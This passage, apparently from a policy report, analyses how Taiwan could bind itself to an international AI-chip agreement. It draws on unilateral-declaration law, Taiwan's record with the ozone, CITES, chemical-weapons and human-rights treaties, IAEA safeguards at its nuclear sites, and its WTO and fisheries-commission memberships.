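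The International Law Commission (2006), a group of legal experts that works for the UN General Assembly, later turned these judgments and other examples into ten Guiding Principles. Under these principles, a government binds itself when it makes a public declaration that shows it means to be bound. The speaker needs authority, which presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have automatically and other ministers may have in their own fields. The promise has to be clear and specific, and if its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies.

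A government can't revoke such a promise arbitrarily. Under the principles, whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about ending it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. The principles also say that one government's declaration can't impose duties on another unless that government clearly accepts them.

One of the Commission's examples, Egypt's April 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal, involved a situation similar to TSMC's. Egypt had nationalised the canal the year before, and other countries' shipping depended on it. The Commission treats Egypt's promises about running the canal as addressed to the whole international community, including governments outside the existing canal treaty.

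It also cites a 1952 note in which Colombia's foreign minister accepted Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later held void under Colombian law because he had no authority to make the commitment, yet Colombia has not challenged it internationally. A promise can therefore bind a government internationally without having any force in its domestic law. A Taiwanese president could promise foreign governments a limit on chips, but TSMC would not have to obey it until Taiwanese law required it to.

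### Whether the law covers Taiwan

Both the court and the Commission wrote about states. If Taiwan is a state, as Taipei maintains, the rules apply to it directly, and it doesn't need a depositary's approval to make a declaration. Most governments don't accept that it is a state, so the harder question is whether a government without general recognition can bind itself the same way.

In *The Application of International Human Rights Law to Unrecognised Entities*, Tsai (2015) argues that Taiwan can make binding declarations. She treats this capacity as closely tied to the capacity to make treaties, and says Taiwan needs both because only its own government can protect rights on the island. The point about control also applies to chips, since Beijing can't enforce anything at TSMC. But Tsai also relies on the principle that people shouldn't lose rights when their government loses recognition.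 Nobody holds a comparable right to a limit on chip production, so her argument is weaker for an AI agreement.

A 2018 article by Sergeev, in *Unilateral Law and Non-State Actors*, reaches a similar conclusion with more conditions. Sergeev argues that a non-state body can bind itself if it is important enough, if other international actors at least partly recognise its act, and if it has a legitimate ground for acting, and finds that Taiwan's human-rights commitments meet all three conditions. The evidence of recognition is thin because it consists of reports on Taiwan by the US State Department and Amnesty International, which can report on a government's conduct without accepting its promise as law.

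Sergeev's second condition, that only those who have recognised the declaration can claim rights under it, is still useful to anyone drafting an AI agreement. The Parties could meet it by each replying in writing that they accept Taiwan's declaration and will rely on it, adding that the reply does not recognise Taiwan as a state.

The drafters could also provide for such declarations in the agreement itself. Tsai describes a precedent from divided Germany. A protocol to the railway conventions of 1952 and 1961 let "territorial parts of states" adopt the rules by putting them into their own law. East and West Germany both notified the Swiss government, the depositary, in 1964. The Swiss told the other members that the conventions would apply in both from 1 January 1965. Tsai doubts that domestic legislation would have had this effect without the protocol.

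Relying on China's ratification instead has little legal support. Köhler argues that China's approval of the UN convention on contracts for the international sale of goods should not bind Taiwan and that Taiwanese companies count as outside the convention.

Enforcing a declaration in court would be very difficult. Only states can bring or defend cases at the International Court of Justice, so a government that sued Taiwan there would have to treat it as a state. National courts are more flexible. *An Unrecognized State in Foreign and International Courts* describes how courts in the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan have given Taiwan a state-like status without recognition. *Territorial Status Triggering a Functional Approach to Statehood* (2020) proposes turning such exceptions into a general rule. But a national court is unlikely to order a halt at a fab in Hsinchu. If Taiwan broke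 its promise, other governments would have to respond with protests or trade measures. Taiwan's record with four treaties shows how such responses have worked.

### The ozone treaty and its exception for non-Parties

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and to clean circuit boards. Its drafters feared that factories would move to countries that did not join. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) therefore requires the Parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from "any State not party" and, later, exports to those states. The article also covers some products that contain the chemicals.

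Under an exception in Article 4(8), a Party may trade with a non-Party if a meeting of the Parties determines that the non-Party fully complies with the control measures and has submitted the data to show it. A committee of ten Parties has assessed such data. The clause separates compliance from membership, as an AI agreement would need to do for Taiwan.

Taiwan had trouble using the clause because it also refers to a "State", and a favourable decision would have had to come from a meeting that included China. British government files from 1993 show officials looking for a way round this. *Montreal Protocol* (Hogwood, 1993), a Foreign Office minute dated 12 January, set out when the Parties could next take a formal decision on Taiwan. A colleague had asked whether China would have to be party to that decision.

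The British preferred a solution that needed no decision. If Taiwan was not a state, it could not be a "State not party", and the protocol's trade ban didn't apply to it. A Foreign Office letter of 22 January, headed *Montreal Protocol* (1993), reports that a legal adviser considered this a legitimate interpretation of Article 4. But European law banned trade with "non-Parties", a term that plainly included Taiwan. Hogwood asked diplomats in Brussels to get the other governments to agree that Taiwan was exempt, and by June he was checking a new European draft. Barrett (1993) replied in *Montreal Protocol* that most of the draft now said "any State not party", but that one article still used the old term.

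This reading kept trade open but undermined the purpose of the ban. It exempted Taiwan because of its status, so Taiwan would still have been exempt if it had doubled its CFC output. Later laws handled the problem better by considering compliance. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000* allow imports from "a party or a complying country", and the *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* kept that category while adding newer chemicals. The European Union's 2009 regulation applies the trade bans to any "territory not covered by the Protocol", but the European Commission can lift them if the territory's authorities comply fully and submit data.

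Taiwan wrote the treaty's controls into its own rules. The economics ministry issued a regulation on the controlled chemicals in 1993. A later regulation, from 2007, bans imports of ozone-depleting substances, and Taiwan has notified the WTO of the ban. Taiwan's use of these chemicals has fallen sharply over the past three decades.

### The 1994 American ban on wildlife products

Taiwan can't join CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species. The convention lets its Parties trade with non-members that issue documents comparable to CITES permits, so Taiwan could keep trading by issuing such documents. But in the early 1990s, Taiwan didn't enforce its bans on selling rhinoceros horn and tiger bone well enough to stop traditional medicine shops from selling them.

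The Pelly Amendment, an American law, allows the president to ban imports from a country whose nationals undermine international protection of endangered species. In September 1993 the interior secretary certified under it that nationals of both Taiwan and China were doing so. On 11 April 1994 President Clinton announced a ban on wildlife products from Taiwan, which took effect that August. It covered goods such as reptile-leather shoes and coral jewellery, worth roughly $20 million to $25 million a year.

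The banned goods were a tiny part of Taiwan's exports, but the ban was embarrassing and the United States could have widened it. In October 1994 Taiwan amended its Wildlife Conservation Law to raise the penalties for illegal trade. It also set up a specialised enforcement unit and increased shop inspections. The United States lifted the ban at the end of June 1995, less than a year after it began.

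The speed of the change suggests that the sanctions worked, though they probably weren't the only cause. Conservation groups had been campaigning for a boycott of Taiwanese goods, and Taiwan had begun tightening its controls earlier. The pressure was also unequal, since Clinton imposed no ban on China, which had received the same certification. Taiwan couldn't challenge the ban under world trade rules because it didn't join the WTO until 2002. It could challenge such a ban today, so trade penalties in an AI agreement would have to fit within WTO exceptions.

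### Trade limits under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Taiwan has had less to gain from following the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the treaty makes no exception for non-members that comply. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) notes that Taiwan says it adheres to several weapons treaties but can't join this one. Taiwan ratified the earlier ban on biological weapons by depositing its document with the United States, one of that treaty's three depositaries. Washington ended this arrangement when it switched diplomatic relations to Beijing in 1979. The chemical treaty's depositary is the UN Secretary-General.

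The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, which Parties may transfer only to one another. Since April 2000 the same rule has applied to Schedule 2. Companies use thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, in inks and dyes, but it can also be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Parties may sell these to countries outside the convention, but only with a government certificate stating how the buyer will use them.

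An ink manufacturer in Taiwan therefore can't order thiodiglycol from a supplier in Germany if Germany treats the island as outside the convention, regardless of Taiwan's conduct. The British argument about ozone wouldn't help, because the Montreal Protocol bans trade with a "State not party", which might not include an entity that is not a state, while the Schedule 2 rule allows trade only with "States Parties", and Taiwan is not one. A government could still choose to treat the island as covered by China's membership.

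Taiwan nonetheless controls its own exports of sensitive chemicals, using the list of the Australia Group, another export-control group it can't join. *Global Non-Proliferation and the Taiwan Dilemma* (Kassenova, 2012) gives three reasons why Taiwan follows such rules voluntarily: American pressure, a wish to belong to the international community, and trade. Japan and the United States make high-tech sales harder for buyers with weak controls. Good export controls can therefore get Taiwan easier access to American technology, but nothing Taiwan does will allow a German supplier to ship it thiodiglycol.

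### Human-rights covenants and invited reviewers

Taiwan made its most elaborate promise on human rights. In 1967, while it still held China's seat at the UN, it signed the two main UN covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The legislature approved them in March 2009, without the reservations it had attached to an earlier bill, and President Ma Ying-jeou signed the instruments of ratification in May. Taiwan sent the instruments to the UN, which refused them about a month later, citing Resolution 2758.

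The government had expected the rejection and prepared a law to give the covenants domestic force. Tsai explains that Taiwan's constitutional court had suggested a properly ratified treaty would automatically become domestic law, but the status of a rejected treaty was unclear. The 2009 Act resolved this by giving the covenants' rights provisions "domestic legal status". It also required every level of government to correct conflicting laws and practices within two years of the Act taking effect.

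The UN committees that monitor the covenants don't examine Taiwan, and China has never reported to them on the island. Taiwan therefore copied their procedure. The government writes a report, and civil society groups can submit their own. Foreign experts, some of them former members of the UN committees, then visit Taiwan, question officials and publish recommendations. The reviewers for the first round, which ended in March 2013, included the human-rights lawyers Manfred Nowak and Philip Alston.

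Outside review made the failures public but didn't force anyone to correct them. In June 2014, after the two-year deadline had passed, officials were still working through more than 260 laws and measures they had identified as possibly incompatible. The 2013 reviewers urged an immediate halt to executions, but Taiwan executed six people the following month. Ignoring this advice wasn't necessarily a breach, because the covenant doesn't forbid the death penalty outright, and the government stood to lose only some credibility.

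### What made Taiwan's adherence credible

The four cases differ mainly in who checked Taiwan's conduct and what a failure would cost it.

| Treaty | Taiwan's own law | Outside check | Effect of Taiwan's conduct on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Regulations on the controlled chemicals | Data that other governments could compare with the treaty's limits | Could earn an exemption from trade bans |
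| CITES | Wildlife Conservation Law, stricter from 1994 | US officials and conservation groups | US ban imposed for weak enforcement, lifted after reforms |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Export controls on sensitive chemicals | None under the treaty | Little or none under the treaty |
| Human-rights covenants | Implementing Act of 2009 | Invited foreign experts | None |

A domestic statute seems necessary in every case, because officials and courts in Taiwan act on Taiwanese law. But a statute isn't enough if the penalties are weak or the authorities don't impose them. In 2006 and 2007 a Taiwanese trading company made 14 sales of computers destined for North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes. *A ‘Black Hole’ in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (Kassenova, 2011) reports that those responsible received only minimum suspended sentences.

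Published data let outsiders judge whether Taiwan is keeping a promise without entering the country, though they have to rely on figures that Taiwan produces itself. Reviewers can test those figures, much as conservation groups checked shops for tiger bone. Of the four features, the cost of a breach probably mattered most. Taiwan reformed its wildlife enforcement within months of a sanction that affected about $20 million of trade. The human-rights reviews had better experts and a clearer statute but produced slower results. However, only one of these cases involved an actual penalty, and stopping illegal sales in medicine shops costs a government much less than limiting its largest industry.

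### What a declaration on AI chips would have to say

Courts prefer to read declarations narrowly, so a vague one would commit Taiwan to almost nothing. If Taiwan promised to "support the aims" of an AI agreement, TSMC could double its output without Taiwan breaking the promise. The International Law Commission cites the example of statements that the five recognised nuclear powers issued to a UN disarmament conference in April 1995. Other governments doubted that these were binding, and the Commission remarked that the content of the statements justified the doubt.

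A useful declaration would therefore need numbers, dates and named facilities. It would also need to cover each of the four duties separately, because Taiwan's existing law supports some much better than others.

| Duty | A promise specific enough to rely on | What current law provides | What needs a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count output | Report every AI processor made in Taiwan, by fab and designer, each quarter | Officials can demand exporters' records | A duty to report domestic sales and stock; power to share figures abroad |
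| Screen buyers | Refuse exports to every buyer on the agreement's list | The ministry can list buyers and require permits | Mandatory refusal; criminal penalties for sales to listed buyers anywhere |
| Admit inspectors | Let the agreement's inspectors into named fabs within a set number of days | Taiwanese officials can inspect exporters | A right of entry for foreign inspectors; protection for trade secrets |
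| Limit or halt production | Keep output below a stated number and stop production on a defined signal | Export quotas only | Power to cap or stop production; rules on compensation |

The declaration would also have to define an AI processor, for which Taiwan could borrow the American transistor formula.

President Lai could promise better buyer screening almost at once, because the ministry can add names to its list by notice. He could also offer partial figures on exports if TSMC's customers agreed to share them. He would need opposition votes in the legislature for inspections and production limits. If he announced them first and the bill failed, other governments might say that Taiwan had broken an international promise, while TSMC could continue as before. It would be safer to pass the statute first and attach it to the declaration. A promise merely to propose a bill would repeat the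 weakness of the ART.

Taiwan would need to say how the promise could end. Otherwise, a government that had cut its own chip production in reliance on Taiwan's limit could argue that a sudden withdrawal was arbitrary. Taipei could reply that circumstances had changed, for instance because China had expanded its fabs. A clause requiring a year's notice, with earlier release if an agreed body found that a major Party had broken its limits, would make such disputes less likely.

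None of this would oblige other governments to give Taiwan anything. The AI agreement could create a reward for complying and a penalty for not complying by borrowing the ozone treaty's clause on non-Parties that meet its terms. The Parties might ban exports of new chipmaking machines to outsiders but exempt any "State or separate customs territory" that met the agreement's limits. This wording would cover Taiwan under the name it uses at the WTO. Unlike the British reading of 1993, it would also make the exemption depend on compliance.

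Someone would still have to decide whether Taiwan complied. If that required consensus among the Parties, China could block the exemption even if TSMC were well within the limit. The drafters could instead let a technical committee decide from the data, and its decision would stand unless a large majority of the Parties voted to overrule it. China might find this easier to accept if the committee ruled only on production figures and said nothing about Taiwan's status.

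The Parties would also have to be willing to use the penalty. Americans could easily do without Taiwanese coral jewellery in 1994, but the Parties to an AI agreement would depend on TSMC for phones, cars and data centres as well as AI processors. If the only response to a breach was to stop buying from TSMC, Taipei could reasonably expect that nobody would do it. Delaying the next delivery of lithography machines would be a more credible threat, since it would slow TSMC's expansion without immediately interrupting its customers' supply.

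## International nuclear inspections in Taiwan

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have checked Taiwan's nuclear sites for more than fifty years, although Taiwan lost its place in the agency in 1971. They use accounts, seals, cameras and visits, together known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material in peaceful use has not gone into weapons. These inspections are the nearest precedent for putting international inspectors in a TSMC fab. They rest on signed agreements, whereas Taiwan has only promised to follow certain other treaties.

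### How the agreements survived 1971

Taipei signed and ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. An Australian government list, *Signatories to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1971), shows that it signed on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened. The IAEA's annual report for 1971–72 dates its ratification to 27 January 1970. Taipei could deposit its ratification in Washington because the United States was one of the treaty's three depositaries. NTI's *Taiwan*, a profile by an American group that works on nuclear risks, correctly states that Taiwan cannot now join the treaty independently, but it leaves out the 1970 ratification.

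Two safeguards agreements from this period still matter, and they are usually known by their IAEA document numbers. INFCIRC/133, between Taipei and the IAEA, covers a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from Canada. It took effect on 13 October 1969, according to the IAEA's *Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969). INFCIRC/158 includes the United States as a third party and covers what Americans supplied. The IAEA's *Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) shows that the three parties signed it on 6 December 1971. Taiwan's regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, dates it to 1964 in *IAEA*, but that is the date of an earlier agreement that INFCIRC/158 replaced.

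The UN General Assembly had given China's seat to Beijing six weeks before the signing. The IAEA's Board of Governors did the same on 9 December, only three days after the signing. Taipei had been on that board since an IAEA election in September. After the board's decision, the agency ended its technical aid to Taiwan, but its next annual report still listed both agreements as in force, along with three reactors on the island.

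Beijing objected, telling the United Nations on 29 September 1972 that Taipei's signatures on multilateral treaties in China's name since 1949 were "illegal and null and void". This clearly covered Taipei's NPT ratification, but it is less clear that it covered the two agreements, one of which had only two parties and the other three.

The agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, felt obliged to inspect as long as the agreements were in force, according to a telegram from Romania's embassy in Vienna (Wilson Center's *Telegram 078639* (1972)). The agency planned a visit for 23–25 October, mainly because Canada wanted one. A Canadian diplomat hoped Beijing would see that the inspections protected China too (Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (1972)). But the Romanian diplomat D. Aninoiu (1972) reported in November that Beijing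 had told Canada it rejected any further contact between the agency and Taiwan, including inspections.

The inspectors had still gone to Taiwan. Agency officials argued that the agreements remained valid and that no IAEA body had cancelled them. Romania, which had proposed the December 1971 resolution, considered the visit a breach of it. But another telegram in the Wilson Center's collection, dated 29 November, advised against raising this at the board unless Beijing asked. The telegrams are second-hand accounts from a government friendly to Beijing, though they fit the agency's published records. Beijing did not join the IAEA until 1984, when the inspections were already routine.

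### Who owes what to whom

INFCIRC/158 is a "transfer" agreement because it transferred the United States' right of inspection to the IAEA. Under a 1955 agreement on nuclear cooperation, American officials could inspect the equipment and material that the United States supplied to Taiwan. The United States suspended that right for everything on a list kept by the IAEA, and the agency took over the inspections.

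Taipei promises not to use anything on the list for a military purpose, and the United States makes the same promise about plutonium and similar material that Taiwan sends to it. Taipei also has to report new supplies, normally within two weeks of their arrival, and any plutonium it produces. It can't move listed material to a building the agency has not yet accepted.

The list also grows automatically. If Taiwan had bought uranium from a supplier that asked for no safeguards and used it in an American reactor, the uranium would have gone on the list, along with the plutonium that formed inside it and any laboratory that later stored that plutonium. The US foreign direct product rule can similarly cover a chip because of the machine that made it.

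If the IAEA can no longer carry out its duties, the items concerned come off the list and the United States regains its right to inspect them. The agency may also give the US government what it knows about them. So if the IAEA had decided to stop inspecting Taiwan, American inspectors would have returned. If Taiwan breaks the agreement, the IAEA's board can demand a remedy and then use the penalties in the agency's statute, but one of these is the suspension of membership rights, which Taiwan doesn't have.

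Any of the three parties can leave the three-way agreement on six months' notice, but safeguards continue on plutonium already produced until the IAEA agrees to end them. Otherwise, the agreement lasts as long as US–Taiwan nuclear cooperation, which the two sides renewed in 2014 through AIT and TECRO. In that renewal, Taiwan agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, the two routes to material for a bomb. INFCIRC/133 has no notice clause and lasts until safeguards end on the Canadian reactor and its material.

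### What inspectors do and how the IAEA reports it

Inspectors audit a plant's records, compare them with its design and measure the nuclear material on site. If a store begins the year with 100 kg of material, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If the inspectors find 104 kg, 1 kg is "unaccounted for", and they have to decide whether the cause is measurement error or theft. By 1972 the International Atomic Energy Agency was using portable instruments to analyse fresh fuel and cameras to watch reactors during shutdowns. It was also testing long-range cameras that could read the serial numbers on used fuel under water.

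The original agreements cover only listed items and the places that hold them. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, the IAEA drew up a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and wider use of environmental samples. Taiwan accepted these measures in 1998 through an exchange of letters between its regulator and the agency. Based on the dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), only five states had a protocol in force by the end of that year.

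Taiwan is not among the states on that list. According to a footnote, the IAEA applies safeguards "for Taiwan, China", and its relations with the authorities there are "non-governmental" by decision of its board. The IAEA's safeguards report for 2025 treats Taiwan the same way. It gives a figure for states, adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote, and includes a disclaimer that its wording implies no opinion on anyone's legal status.

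In 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that the declared nuclear material in 61 states remained in peaceful use. For another 75, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which means that inspectors also found no sign of anything undeclared. The agency has drawn this broader conclusion for Taiwan since the mid-2000s, which it could not have done in the 1980s.

### The covert weapons programme

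Taiwan's military began planning for nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. Canada supplied a reactor to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which was civilian in name but worked closely with the military. The reactor started up in 1973. India used plutonium from a reactor of the same type in its 1974 nuclear test.

The IAEA saw the danger early. The Romanian telegram of 29 November 1972 reports that the October visit had found "nothing worrying", but that the reactor might produce 10 to 15 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA considers 8 kg enough for a bomb. The telegram gives the reactor's output as 600 megawatts, which must be a mistake, because the agency's own table lists 40. The plutonium estimate is still about right, because a reactor like this makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day, or about 12 kg over 300 days at 40 megawatts.

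Taiwan needed a reprocessing plant to extract that plutonium from the used fuel. In the early 1970s the United States persuaded West Germany to block the sale of one, and the institute built a small laboratory of its own. By 1976 American officials suspected that the institute was reprocessing fuel, and IAEA inspectors had also raised questions about the reactor's fuel. That September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised Washington that Taiwan would neither develop nuclear weapons nor reprocess fuel. The United States wanted more than a promise, and in 1977 it sent its own experts to the institute. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing equipment and shut the reactor down for a time.

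The work resumed quietly in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and deputy director of the institute, was by then reporting to the CIA. In January 1988 the agency took him out of Taiwan. Chiang, who had since become president, died that month, and the United States pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. Taiwan closed the reactor for good and gave up the heavy water the reactor needed to run. There is no evidence that Taiwan ever built a bomb.

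The inspectors deserve some of the credit. They tracked the reactor's fuel, which made it risky to remove enough for a weapon, and their questions added to the suspicion in 1976. But they had no right to look for weapons design work on a computer, and they did not uncover the plans that Chang described. Ordinary inspections may also have missed small plutonium experiments from before the mid-1980s, which environmental samples later revealed, according to diplomats in Vienna who spoke to reporters in 2004.

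Washington learned of Taiwan's plans through intelligence and could stop them because it controlled Taiwan's fuel supply. In the mid-1980s, nuclear plants generated about half of Taiwan's electricity, and their reactors ran on enriched uranium from the United States. Taiwan also depended on American arms. The IAEA had no comparable leverage. Intelligence and American leverage were probably the most important factors, though Washington would have had much less time to act without the inspectors' fuel counts.

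### Comparing a reactor with a fab

Nuclear inspections cover two of the four duties an AI agreement might impose: admitting inspectors and counting. How well they would transfer to chip plants depends on how similar those plants are to nuclear plants.

| | Nuclear reactor | Leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Fuel assemblies with serial numbers | Wafers, then the usable dies on them |
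| How secret the process is | Basic designs are widely known | Process details are among TSMC's main assets |
| Sites in Taiwan | Three research reactors in 1972; later three power plants as well | Production in Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung, plus packaging plants |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium | Probably tens of thousands of AI processors |
| Traces of diversion | Radiation and particles | Almost none |

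The number of sites is manageable in both cases. Wafers are also fairly easy to count because each has its own identification mark, and the fab's software tracks it through hundreds of steps. An inspector could compare the software's records with deliveries of blank wafers and with what the packaging plants receive.

Defective dies are a bigger problem. Suppose a fab makes 20,000 wafers of AI processors a month, with 64 dies on each, or 1.28 million dies. If 75% of them work but the fab reports 70%, it can hide 64,000 working dies a month even if every wafer is accounted for. Inspectors would need to see the test results and watch the rejected dies being destroyed. This discrepancy is similar to what nuclear inspectors call "material unaccounted for". It may be harder to resolve, because the true proportion of working dies changes as engineers improve the process, and TSMC guards that figure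 closely.

In terms of secrecy, a fab is more like a uranium enrichment plant than a reactor. In 1972 the IAEA was already studying how to inspect enrichment plants, and its annual report describes procedures that allow for "limited access to certain areas". Inspectors measure what enters and leaves the secret part of the plant without looking inside. They could do the same at TSMC, checking wafers at the doors and test results at the end without seeing how the machines are set. TSMC would still have to trust the inspectors, since anyone who counts wafers learns roughly how many processors Nvidia has ordered.

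Diverted chips would be much harder to find than diverted plutonium. Plutonium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later, while a processor on its way to an undeclared data centre looks like any other cargo. But a few missing chips would hardly matter, whereas a few missing kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. Secret production is also less of a worry with chips, because a leading-edge fab costs well over $10 billion and needs ASML's lithography machines. The institute's reprocessing equipment fitted into a laboratory.

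The nuclear agreements are less useful as a model for limiting production. They let Taiwan run as many declared reactors as it liked, as long as the material stayed in peaceful use. The closest thing to an ordered halt was the 1988 closure of a reactor that didn't earn money or supply electricity to homes.

### Would the same conditions hold for chips?

The IAEA could keep inspecting in Taiwan after 1971 because its lawyers only had to defend existing agreements, and its board, which recognised Beijing, did not have to approve a new one with Taipei. No such agreements exist for chips, so an inspection body would have to make its first agreement with Taiwan's authorities while China watched and perhaps voted. The 1998 exchange of letters suggests a way to do this, since it gave the agency much wider access without a new treaty or a signing ceremony, although it extended an existing agreement.

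Washington would also need inspection rights that it could transfer to the international body. In 1955 it made inspections a condition of supplying nuclear equipment, and it could later transfer that right to the IAEA. For TSMC's fabs, it would first have to obtain such a right, either from Taipei through AIT and TECRO or by attaching conditions to new American machines. The Dutch government could attach similar conditions to new ASML machines. If drafters also copied the fallback clause, these governments could resume their own inspections whenever the international body failed, which would give China a reason not to obstruct that body.

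The suppliers' interest in inspections is less certain for chips than it was for nuclear technology. Canada pushed for the 1972 visit because it was partly responsible for how Taiwan used its reactor, and a Taiwanese bomb would have been a disaster for Washington. Washington would want to know about chip sales to China, but it might be less keen on inspectors counting the chips that go to American companies.

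Taipei would probably accept the terms. It has tolerated "Taiwan, China" in the footnotes for decades, and the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Introduction* presents the inspections as a sign of Taiwan's commitment to the NPT. Taiwan has little prospect of rejoining the agency, whose statute reserves membership for "states" (Defense One, 2020). It got fuel and reactors in return for inspections. A chip agreement would have to offer something of similar value, such as secure access to lithography machines.

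Beijing's response to inspections at TSMC is the hardest to predict. It rejected the nuclear inspections in 1972 but has tolerated them since joining the IAEA, and in 2011 China and Taiwan signed an accord on nuclear safety and emergency reporting. The obvious reason is that the inspections help keep nuclear weapons out of Taiwan and require nothing of China. Inspections at TSMC could also benefit China if they showed that American companies were staying within an agreed limit. If their main purpose was to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers, Beijing would have good reason to object and, unlike in 1972, would probably already be a member of the body that sent the inspectors.

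## Organisations that admit Taiwan under another name

China and Taiwan already belong to several of the same international organisations. The drafters of those organisations' rules avoided the question of statehood by defining Taiwan by something it does, such as running its own customs or operating a fishing fleet. An AI agreement could similarly define Taiwan by its chip manufacturing.

### A customs territory in the World Trade Organization

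The WTO's founding agreement is open to any state and to any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its external trade. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor, the GATT, on 1 January 1990 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, a name that lists the islands its government controls. *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO* distinguishes this application, which Taiwan made itself, from Hong Kong's entry, which Britain sponsored.

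Taiwan had concluded its main deals for joining the WTO, including those with the United States, Japan and the European Union, by the summer of 1998. But under an "informal" understanding it could join only after China, according to China Law & Practice's *Taiwan WTO Survey* (2001). Trade ministers approved China's terms on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's a day later. China became a member on 11 December and Taiwan on 1 January 2002.

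China had no vote on Taiwan's application, so it must have secured this order through other governments. It probably cared about the order because existing members negotiate terms with applicants, so if Taiwan had joined first, it would have had a say over China's terms. China could accept the label more easily because Hong Kong was already a member as a customs territory.

The WTO's notice of Taiwan's entry, *Protocol of Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan* (2001), records that Taiwan deposited "an instrument of ratification" with the director-general on 2 December 2001. Taiwan can therefore ratify a multilateral treaty if it is open to customs territories and its depositary doesn't follow the UN's practice.

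Taiwan is a full member of the WTO, so it can vote, bring complaints against other members and face complaints from them. A note in the WTO agreement says that "country" includes customs territories, so the drafters didn't need separate rules for them. In return for membership, Taiwan has to keep its tariffs within agreed limits and follow the same trade rules as other members. These rules generally forbid export quotas, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. An AI agreement that capped only TSMC's exports would need to fit one of the exceptions, while a cap on total production would be less likely to conflict with the rules.

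### A fishing entity in the Pacific

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna and other migratory fish, is a closer model for an AI agreement because its members limit an industry's output and send inspectors to check it. Taiwan has one of the region's largest fishing fleets.

The term "fishing entity" comes from a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, which doesn't define it. Chen's *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries* (2014) quotes several diplomats and lawyers who took it to mean Taiwan. A Taiwanese adviser suspected that the drafters used the plural, "fishing entities", because nobody wanted to single Taiwan out at a UN conference.

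Article 9 of WCPFC's *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks* lets a fishing entity take part in the commission's work, "including decision-making", if it agrees to be bound. Under an annex, the entity does this by delivering a written instrument to the depositary, the government of New Zealand, and its commitment takes effect 30 days later. It can withdraw on a year's notice.

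On 5 September 2000, the day the convention opened for signature, Taiwan signed a separate document under the name "Chinese Taipei" instead of the convention itself. In that document, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), Taiwan declared that it intended to be bound once it had met its own legal requirements. It took the final step on 2 November 2004, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*. The ministry lists China's accession thirty days later, on 2 December. New Zealand accepted Taiwan's document even though it recognises Beijing.

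As a fishing entity, Taiwan has the same duties as the states and most of the same powers:

| Matter | Taiwan | States that have joined |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits and the budget | Takes part in decisions | Take part in decisions |
| Chairing the commission | Can vote but can't serve | Can vote and serve |
| Headquarters and executive director | No say | Decide |
| Inviting new states to join | No say | Decide by consensus |
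| Amending the convention | Can propose changes | Can propose changes, and bring them into force by ratifying them |
| Disputes | Either side can demand binding arbitration | Procedures of the 1995 UN agreement |

The commission normally decides by consensus, which means no member formally objects. If that fails, most questions of substance go to a vote, which needs a three-quarters majority among members of a Pacific islands fisheries agency and another among the remaining members. Decisions on how to divide the total catch always need consensus, so China and Taiwan can each block them. But Ligaiula reports that at a meeting in Manila, both dropped their preference for higher catches of South Pacific albacore so that a compromise could pass.

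### What Beijing resisted in the fisheries talks

Taiwan stayed away from the first negotiating session, in 1994, because it couldn't take part as the Republic of China. It attended the second as "Chinese Taipei" and sat under the letter T, between Solomon Islands and Tonga. The organisers displayed no national flags.

Taiwan wanted the same status as the states, while China wanted it to be an observer that promised in writing to follow the conservation rules. China accepted that the rules should bind Taiwan's fleet, but argued that this had nothing to do with Taiwan's political status. China objected when a draft put the provision on fishing entities under the heading "Signature, ratification", because the heading might suggest that Taiwan was a state. Taiwan objected that the draft gave it a state's obligations without matching rights, and warned that no democratic legislature would approve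 such terms.

Chen describes how the chairman found a compromise. Most delegations rejected observer status for Taiwan because they wanted the convention to cover every large fleet. China also tried to keep Taiwan out of budget decisions, but gave way after Taiwan pointed out that it would be a major contributor to the budget. The negotiators moved the details to an annex and called Taiwan's document an "arrangement", because China thought "protocol" sounded like a treaty and Taiwan thought "declaration" sounded unilateral. China abstained when the conference adopted the convention, but joined four years later.

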